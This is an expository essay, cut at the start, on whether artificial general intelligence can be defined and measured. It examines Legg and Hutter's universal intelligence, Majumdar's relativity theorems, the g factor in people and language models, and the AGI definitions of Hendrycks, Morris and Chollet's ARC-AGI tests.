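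They also have an argument about energy. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This would be right if every task needed its own share, but a child who learns to add doesn't have to learn each of the infinitely many sums separately.

How much a generalist loses to specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues combined a small network that did well on small collections of images with a large network that did well on a big collection, adding a penalty for relying on the large one. On both the small and big collections, the combination did about as well as the better of the two networks. Both tasks were image recognition, so this is only modest evidence about generality, but the combined system didn't show the loss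 we would expect from the energy argument.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter found a way to include every computable task without counting them all equally. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In a chess environment, the actions would be moves, the observations would be positions on the board, and the reward would come from winning. They define the intelligence of an agent π as:

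Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summing over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean the following:

- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
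- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments and equal shares of a finite total would all be zero.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They note that intelligence tests rely on this principle. The expected answer to "What comes after 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next value is 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments,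 but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights.

In clear cases, the measure gives sensible results. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a crude program that just remembers which action has earned the most reward after each observation. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it could pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

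AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had described earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The same problem makes the measure hard to use as a test, so Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

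The formula also weakens the complaint by Goldfeder and colleagues that universal intelligence is infeasible for any finite system. Because the formula is a weighted sum, an agent can score well without being strong everywhere. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable agents can come as close as you like to AIXI's score, at least if later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Their proof uses a table of what AIXI would do in every situation for a certain number of steps. Nobody could build such a table, so high scores may still be out of reach in practice. But the definition is consistent, it covers everything computable, and finite machines can in principle score well on it.

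### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, just as the shortest formula depended on whether the language had OR or XOR. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a universal Turing machine called the reference machine serves as the language. In 2007, they argued that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine lengthens a description by at most the length of that translator. They thought the translator would be short for reasonable machines.

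This is a good defence for systems that only make predictions. An ideal predictor with an odd reference machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. Leike and Hutter showed that the defence fails for systems that act.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". They then describe an environment that is just like the others as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks it, its reward drops to zero forever, which they call going to hell. They construct a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of, say, 99%. An AIXI that uses this machine expects at most 1% of the maximum reward from breaking the rule, so it follows the rule whenever it expects more than 1% from doing so. Since it never breaks the rule, it never learns that it wouldn't have been punished.

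If AIXI uses a bad enough reference machine, it can score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure also has its own reference machine, and for every computable agent, including one that does nothing, some choice of that machine gives the agent very nearly the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also prove a result that resembles the no-free-lunch theorems. No agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because some environment always rewards exactly what the other agent does.

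Although Leike and Hutter agree that their reference machines are unnatural, there is no principled way to ban such machines yet, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by comparing how easily different machines can imitate one another, but the method produced no answer. Requiring short translators doesn't solve the problem either. By Leike and Hutter's calculations, a machine that makes AIXI obey a rule whenever it expects more than 1% of the possible reward can imitate an ordinary machine with only 7 extra bits. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even 7 bits divide it by 128.

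Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that Chollet's measure of intelligence has the same weakness. He thinks the mistake is to rate software by itself, when its success also depends on the hardware that runs it and the surroundings in which someone judges the result. He would define all three together, and call one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This comparison needs no weights, but it can't rank most pairs of systems. For example, Deep Blue beats nearly everyone at chess but can't do countless things that nearly everyone can, so neither counts as more adaptable.

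### AGI relative to a task distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar makes the choice of weights part of the definition instead of looking for the right ones. On his definition, an agent A can only be an AGI relative to four things, which he writes as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). T is a set of tasks, and μ is here a task distribution, which specifies how much weight each task receives. Π is a way of scoring performance, and B is a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time.

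The agent then has to meet nine conditions. The most basic is breadth:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is a task drawn at random from the distribution, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the allowed failure rate. If θ is 70% and δ is 5%, the agent has to score at least 70% on at least 95% of the tasks it might meet. Other conditions require it to learn new tasks quickly, benefit from earlier tasks, and judge correctly how likely it is to succeed.

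This is a precise and consistent definition of AGI. Majumdar attacks people who talk about AGI without specifying the four things. He calls their claims undefined, and he calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors". He supports this with several theorems, whose proofs are short enough to check.

He first proves that an agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and puts all the weight on one or the other. A distribution with only one task is not what people mean by general, but the conclusion also holds for broader distributions. For example, an agent without a body might pass on a mixture of office work and fail on a mixture that includes plumbing.

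Majumdar also claims that AGI is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution of tasks can destroy it. He gives more weight to a task that the agent fails, until its failure rate exceeds the allowed rate, δ. But his theorem covers only changes larger than δ. If we allow a failure rate of 5%, he has to shift more than 5% of the weight. A smaller shift can be enough if the agent is already close to the limit, so an agent that fails 4% of the time would need a shift of just over 1%. Only an agent exactly at the limit would fail after an arbitrarily small change, as would a student with exactly the pass mark in an exam.

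Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap. The robustness condition allows an agent to get worse on a small share of tasks, δ, after a slight alteration to them, such as rewording. But Majumdar says that an agent breaks this condition if an alteration makes it noticeably worse on any share of the tasks. The last step of his proof therefore works only if δ is zero.

For a finite list of tasks, we can avoid choosing a distribution by requiring an agent to pass every task. This follows from another theorem, proved by Majumdar, which is supposed to show that we can't do without a distribution. The theorem says that, across all possible weightings of the tasks, an agent's lowest average is its score on its worst task. This is correct, because we could put all the weight on that task. An agent that passes every task therefore passes under every weighting.

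His result about transfer is weak evidence against general intelligence, though he describes it as ruling out unlimited generalisation with finite resources. It is a standard theorem about the gap between an agent's average score on the tasks it practised and its average score on new ones. The gap shrinks as the number of practice tasks grows, unless the agent memorises more and more about them.

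Majumdar also argues that no finite number of tests could settle whether an agent is an AGI unless we know something about the distribution of tasks. He compares a distribution on which the agent does well with one that also contains a task it fails. His argument relies on the chance that this task never comes up during testing, but that chance quickly becomes tiny as the number of tests grows. If the task makes up 6% of the distribution, 100 random tests will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Tests can't distinguish an agent that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 5.001% of the time, but opinion polls have the same problem with close elections.

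The theorem Majumdar considers most decisive is about certification. He argues from Rice's theorem that no program can correctly determine for every agent, by reading its code, whether it is an AGI. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can always tell which ones do. This holds because some programs run forever, and there is no general method for telling which ones will stop.

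But Majumdar's agents have a limited time to run. If the list of tasks is also finite, a certifier could run the agent on every task, stop it when its time ran out, and work out the results. This might take billions of years, but it would always give the right answer. Rice's theorem applies only if the agents can be any program at all, which his definition doesn't allow.

If we drop the time limit, the theorem does apply, but it applies equally to almost everything else that programs do, including addition. No program can check every other program to see whether it adds correctly. Addition is still a clear idea, and programmers can prove that a particular program adds correctly. Majumdar presents his theorem as an obstacle to AI systems that improve themselves, but it likewise wouldn't stop a system from proving something about one particular successor.

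### Is a relative concept incoherent?

Majumdar is right that generality depends on which tasks we count and how we weight them. Speed is relative too. Someone walking along the aisle of a moving train might be travelling at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 200 relative to the ground, so we can't say how fast she is going until we choose one or the other. But speed is still a coherent idea, and speed limits aren't category errors, because everyone knows they are relative to the road.

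A claim that AGI will arrive by a certain year is incomplete in the same way. OpenAI's charter partly completes it by specifying "most economically valuable work". We could also ask whose work, in which year, and at what cost. Each answer would make the claim more definite and easier to test. If the idea of AGI contained a contradiction, adding details couldn't help, just as more detail about the largest whole number wouldn't help anyone find it.

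Intelligence rankings depend on the choice of tasks, but this would be a worse problem if every sensible choice ranked agents differently. To put an agent that does nothing at the top, Leike and Hutter had to give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes every action forever. No list of jobs or school subjects comes close to that. The winner of a decathlon also depends on the table that converts times and distances into points, but an athlete who won all ten events would win under any reasonable table, and one who didn't compete would never win. The table matters less often if athletes who are good at one event tend to be good at the others. Whether minds that are good at one task tend to be good at others has to be measured, because no theorem about all possible tasks can settle it.

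## Is intelligence a single quantity?

Kevin Kelly denies that minds can be ranked on a single scale from least to most intelligent. In his 2017 essay on The Technium, he imagines trying to rank eight animals this way, including a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a squirrel. Science gives us no such ranking. Kelly thinks this is because intelligence is many kinds of thinking, which each species combines in its own way. For example, a squirrel's memory for acorns is far better than ours, but most of its other abilities are worse. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

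### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

Kelly argues partly by analogy with evolution. He pictures it as a disc, with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim, because all of them have been evolving for the same three billion years. The disc replaces an older picture of a ladder with humans at the top, and he infers that there is no ladder of intelligence either. But species that have been evolving for equally long can still be ranked on a single measure, as cats and blue whales can by weight.

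His list of animals is better evidence, though he admits that they might all have some general intelligence that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose he is right that there are several separate abilities. Here are three imaginary minds with scores out of ten:

| | Memory | Reasoning | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Mind B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mind C | 10 | 9 | 7 |

We can't say whether A or B is smarter until we decide how much each ability counts. If all three count equally, B wins by 19 points to 16. If memory counts double, A wins by 25 to 24. But C beats both at all three abilities, so it comes first whatever the weights. Mathematicians call this a partial order, which means that only some pairs have a definite ranking.

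So even if Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" can mean better than humans on all of them. The usual definitions of superintelligence work this way. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's later definition requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest".

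Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote both definitions and side largely with Kelly. They argue that any formula for combining abilities into one score is arbitrary, because another formula that is about as plausible would give a very different answer. That is a good objection to ranking A against B, but it doesn't affect C. They also doubt that anyone will build a machine like C, because we will probably still be better at some things than a machine built differently from us. Kelly similarly argues that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at everything that takes physical strength or skill.

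These are predictions about what engineers will build, and they may be right. But the prediction that machines won't be smarter than humans makes sense only if "smarter than humans" means something.

Kelly now makes such comparisons himself. In The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he divides human intelligence into reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. He writes that language models already greatly exceed people at the first but lack the other two. He allows that there may be more modes, and in *The Periodic Table of Cognition* he guessed that cognition has dozens or hundreds of elements. A longer list makes it harder for a machine to beat us on every item, but the comparison still means something.

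### The g factor

Kelly's argument matters most if abilities vary independently, and in people they don't. Two tests have a positive correlation if people who do better than average on one also tend to do better than average on the other. A correlation of 0 means there is no such tendency, and a correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

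Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, which they call g. A simple way to extract one starts by rescaling every test so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component. (Factor analysis, a related method, also tries to set aside whatever is peculiar to each test.) If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the weights are equal, and the component's share of the total variance is:

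(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five tests and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, g's share of the variance is 60%. It would be 20%, or one test's worth, if the tests were unrelated, and 100% if they agreed perfectly. In practice, g accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. It also helps predict school results, job performance and health.

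The word "general" means something different here from what it means in "artificial general intelligence". Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use it for correlations between abilities, not for how many abilities someone has. A class of six-year-olds can have a strong g factor although none of them can do algebra. A group of identical geniuses would have no g factor, because they would all get the same scores. So finding a general factor in AI systems would show that we can roughly rank them, not that any of them was an AGI.

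### Three explanations of g

Psychologists have argued for a century about what causes these correlations. Some doubt that g measures any property of the mind. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that intelligence tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions.

One explanation is a single common cause. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this to several poor thermometers in the same room, which roughly agree because they all respond to the same temperature. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory and brain size as the common cause, but none is generally accepted. The alternative is that g resembles an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't make any of them do well.

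Van der Maas and his colleagues prefer an explanation of this second kind, in which abilities help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child to reason, for example, and better reasoning helps the child to learn new words. They borrowed an equation from ecology:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, summing over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the help from the other abilities.

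Suppose there are only two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary, and M is 0.25 in both directions. A child whose limits are both 100 ends up at 133 on each. Another child with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 140 reaches 176 in vocabulary and also does better in reasoning, at 144. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated but equally spread out, the correlation between final abilities will be 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.47. This is as high as in real tests, although the children don't differ in any one underlying quantity.

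Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway instead explain g by the overlap between the mental processes that different test questions require. In their theory, each question requires several processes. No process is necessary for every question, but many questions require control of attention. A person who is weak in one kind of process can't make up for it with another kind. Someone who is very good at rotating shapes in her head, for example, can still fail a puzzle because she loses track of which shapes she has tried. People with good control of their attention therefore tend to do well on many different tests.

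Each explanation has critics. Some very narrow tests turn out to be good measures of g, which counts against the overlap theory. The psychologist Gilles Gignac argues against the mutual-support model on the grounds that g is already stable from the age of three, before abilities have had long to help one another, though van der Maas disputes this. Van der Maas and colleagues think that all three explanations may be partly right. Test scores alone can't settle the matter, because if every ability helps every other equally, the mutual-support model predicts exactly the same correlations as a common cause does.

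Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, but he makes an exception for g. He thinks it combines many things that make a brain efficient, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals. He compares it with horsepower, a meaningful measurement that doesn't explain how cars move. He thinks g is irrelevant to AI because it isn't a mechanism that anyone could build. He defines intelligence as using information to reach a goal in an environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.

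Pinker is right that engineers can't use g to work out how to build an intelligent machine, but a quantity like g could still be useful for comparing machines, as horsepower is for comparing cars. A car with more horsepower can usually accelerate faster, climb steeper hills and tow heavier loads. If AI systems have a similar quantity, we can call one more intelligent than another before anyone knows why.

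### Do AI systems have a general factor?

Researchers have looked for a single quantity of intelligence in AI models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with thousands of models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 were left. They used 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and subjects such as law and medicine. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. They didn't call the result general intelligence, partly because none of the tests covered spatial ability. Some of the tests were also very similar, and scores for European history and American history, for instance, had a correlation of 0.97.

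Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have found the same pattern. The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Its 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that one component captured about half the variance in the underlying data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor across ten benchmarks, and Krakauer found one across five. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models and concluded that the usual ways of reporting scores underestimate how closely benchmarks are related.

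| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because a first component accounts for a larger share of the variance by default when there are fewer tests. Krakauer's 90% also comes from only 19 models.

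Some studies have found more than one factor. An earlier analysis of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on evaluating AI, studies disagree mainly because the models keep changing and the benchmarks cover too little. Epoch AI also found a weak second component, on which models scored higher if they were good at long tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

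Krakauer suggests that the general factor is now breaking up. On a set of four tests, its share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But the second figure comes from four models, whose scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random numbers. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't confirm the change.

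A general factor ranks models but doesn't supply a unit of intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not represent the same difference in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary in the same way. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more intelligent.

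These studies also leave out machines that can't sit the tests. A chess computer can't answer questions about medical ethics, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. If researchers added chess computers, calculators and satellite navigation systems to the sample, the correlations would be much weaker. The general factor therefore describes language models, not machines as a whole. A general factor doesn't help us rank Kelly's animals either. Researchers have found one within several species, including dogs and mice, but we can't use the differences among dogs to work out whether dogs are smarter than parrots.

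### Shared data, scale and money

Schools with good orchestras often have good football teams as well, but this may be because rich schools can afford both, rather than because music helps anyone play football. Money could also produce a general factor in AI, since the developers with the most of it can improve their models at everything customers want.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers do all of it because customers demand all of those abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised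 training data is stronger evidence, though such training might also improve other abilities.

Differences in release date raise the correlations between benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but warned that models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test. When Krakauer tried to correct for this by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. So progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

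Shared training data could also matter. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that absorbs more of it will know more history, medicine and programming. Developers also tune their models to do well on the benchmarks people watch.

Scale is another likely source. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, tended to have higher general scores. The correlation was 0.54, and scores rose most sharply below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the largest of Burnell's three factors correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

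The factor could still be real. If making a network larger improves it at everything, then scale is a common cause, like the temperature in the room with the thermometers. The factor would be less interesting if it appeared only because developers made separate improvements for each test.

Epoch AI suggests checking with a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers haven't prepared for. Haznitrama and colleagues came close when they adapted three psychological tests for language models. Overall scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But scores on one part, a set of visual puzzles in which the model completes a pattern, correlated at only 0.09. At most ten models took that part, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from one of 0.6.

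### Do specialists beat generalists?

Kelly argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers chose its structure and training for that one task, and it was far more accurate than anything before it. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry could match specialists at either task.

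Part of their reason is that tasks can interfere with one another during training. Suppose a network has a single parameter, and one task needs it to be 2 while another needs it to be 6. If the network is trained on both tasks, it may settle on 4, which is wrong for each. But a network with two parameters, and some way to tell which task it is doing, can learn both perfectly. Learning one task can also help with another, as arithmetic helps with physics.

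Many modern systems work somewhat like the network with two parameters, sending each input to whichever parts of the network suit it. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation, and say that a generalist could match a protein specialist if it specialised internally. This concedes a great deal, because a system that contains many specialists and sends each problem to the right one is a generalist to the person using it. Human brains also have specialised parts.

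Language models are the main evidence on the other side. According to Epoch AI, specialised systems dominated language-processing tasks until models trained only to predict ordinary web text overtook them. In Krakauer's data, general models' scores on competition mathematics rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year, and the best scores on school mathematics and programming also rose over the same period. Models that were unusually good at school mathematics for their release date also tended to be unusually good at programming, with a correlation of 0.90.

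Krakauer nevertheless sees signs of specialisation. When he removed the general factor from his five tests and correlated what was left, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. The method itself probably produced most of this negative correlation. The five tests had nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it was much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. The resulting differences always add up to zero, so when some rise, others must fall. With five tests, this alone would give an average correlation of about −0.25.

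The trade-off claim is about specialists and generalists with the same resources, and none of these results compares the two on those terms. AlphaFold shows that concentrating on one task can produce very large gains. Language models show that a generalist with far more data and computing power can overtake specialists, at least when the tasks have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues might reply that the same resources would have produced an even better specialist, and for many tasks they may be right.

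But a generalist doesn't have to beat every specialist to beat people. Even if the best chess, translation and protein programs each outperform a general system in their own field, the general system could still be better at all three than any human.

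## Do the proposed definitions of AGI work?

Even if minds that are good at one task tend to be good at others, someone still has to decide which tasks an AGI must do, and how well. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that nobody has managed this. They set three tests for a definition of AGI:

- It must be feasible, meaning that a system that fits it could exist.
- It must be internally consistent, by which they mean that a definition of something "general" must describe something that really is general.
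- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They apply the tests to seven definitions, including proposals by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) and by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues in *Position* (2023). They find that all seven fail.

| Definition, and who gets the credit for it | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not consistent |
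| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (Morris and colleagues) | Not consistent |
| Do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can (Hassabis) | Not consistent |
| Acquire skills efficiently (Chollet) | Not consistent |
| Combine a wide range of tasks with human-level performance or better (Morris and colleagues) | Not feasible |
| Achieve goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Not feasible |
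| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not assessable |

There are only six distinct definitions here, because the one about economically valuable work appears twice. It comes from OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote. Its two entries have different verdicts, but these don't conflict, because Goldfeder and colleagues list only one failure for each definition.

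A bigger problem is that no definition of AGI could be both feasible and consistent in their senses, so all seven were bound to fail. They call a definition infeasible if it covers every task, and inconsistent if it covers fewer, because then it isn't really general. As in their objection to Chollet, they take "general" to mean "without limit". If generality comes in degrees, the four verdicts of inconsistency no longer follow.

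It is also hard to defend the claim that Morris and colleagues' own definition is infeasible. The level they consider closest to many earlier ideas of AGI requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Skilled adults do each of these tasks with finite brains, and the list of tasks is also finite.

A definition of AGI can be clear even if no one can yet test whether a system meets it. "A planet with life on it" is clear, for example, although astronomers can't check most planets. But people now confidently claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived, and we can't evaluate those claims without such a test.

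### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. They take their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how test scores correlate. The theory puts the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

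Hendrycks and colleagues score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and count it as an AGI if it scores 100%. They adapt psychologists' tests to measure these abilities. For general knowledge, they might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. One reasoning question is whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps inside a sealed can are mouldy.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
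|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. The questions in that part test, for example, whether a model can remember, a day later, the name of someone it met or the ending of a draft novel it read.

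Giving every ability the same weight is arbitrary, and someone who cared more about reasoning than speed would get a different total for GPT-5. But the weights don't affect whether a system counts as an AGI, because a system with full marks for every ability scores 100% under any weights. They only affect how far a system seems to have left to go. So GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean it was a little over halfway to AGI in any sense that would help us predict when AGI will arrive.

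Requiring 100% causes a different problem, because many intelligent people would fail. A blind professor could score only about 90%, since ten of the points are for vision. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are describing a typical educated adult, not listing what every intelligent being must have. That would be fair, but then a system could fall short of their standard and still be generally intelligent.

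They leave out physical skills because they want to measure a mind, not its sensors and limbs. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), this removes six of the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory. The six include smell and touch, but sight and hearing remain, although they also need sensors.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more serious objection. Psychologists validated these tests on people, and it is an open question whether the tests measure the same thing in machines. A person who can repeat a long list of digits backwards probably has a good working memory, which will help her with many other things, but a program of a few lines can do it perfectly without being able to do anything else.

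### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions before writing their own. They concluded that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI needn't be conscious or think as people do. It also needn't have a body or have been put to work. They thought a single threshold was unhelpful and proposed a series of levels, like those for self-driving cars.

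An "Emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one is in the top 10% of skilled adults, an "Exceptional" one is in the top 1%, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. At each level, a system can be narrow or general. Morris and colleagues rated Apple's Siri as competent but narrow. In September 2023, they rated ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI, because it was competent at short essays and simple programs but not at most other tasks.

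People who agree about how good a system is can still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they set the threshold at different levels. Agüera y Arcas, who says that AGI came with language models, uses a standard that fits the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level probably best matches many existing definitions, but they place OpenAI's at the Exceptional level.

The main objection is that a definition based on "most cognitive tasks" needs a list of those tasks, and there isn't one. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

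The choice of which tasks to list could change the result completely, because "Levels of AGI" compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A typical accountant would program far worse than the median programmer and translate Japanese far worse than the median translator. If the list consists mainly of skills like these, no human has ever reached the level of a Competent AGI, but many people have if it consists of everyday tasks, such as planning a journey or writing a letter.

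### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet argued in 2019 that tests of performance measure skill rather than intelligence, and that, in Krakauer's summary, developers can give a system skill by supplying enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how hard the new tasks are. Suppose two students get the same mark in Latin, one after a month of study and the other after three years. Chollet would call the first student more intelligent, provided she hadn't started with an advantage such as knowing Italian.

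He built the ARC-AGI tests on this idea. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes three versions of the test.

In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI methods continued to do poorly on the test until 2024. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about five minutes each. The best competition entry that year solved 24%.

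AI systems now solve nearly all of both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98.5% and 95% for the company's new model. But the foundation believes that leading models have been trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, perhaps because developers had models invent puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the foundation didn't tell it the name of the test or which colour each number stands for. Yet its reasoning used the right colours, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. If a model has had that much training on similar puzzles, a high score shows skill at these puzzles, which is what Chollet wanted to avoid measuring.

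ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The foundation tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set. *Schema* (2026) counts 135 games, of which 25 are public.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes. Suppose people typically finish a level in h actions and an AI system needs a larger number, a. The system then earns this share of the credit for the level:

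(h / a)²

If people need 20 actions, a system that needs 40 gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. This penalises systems that try everything until something works. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

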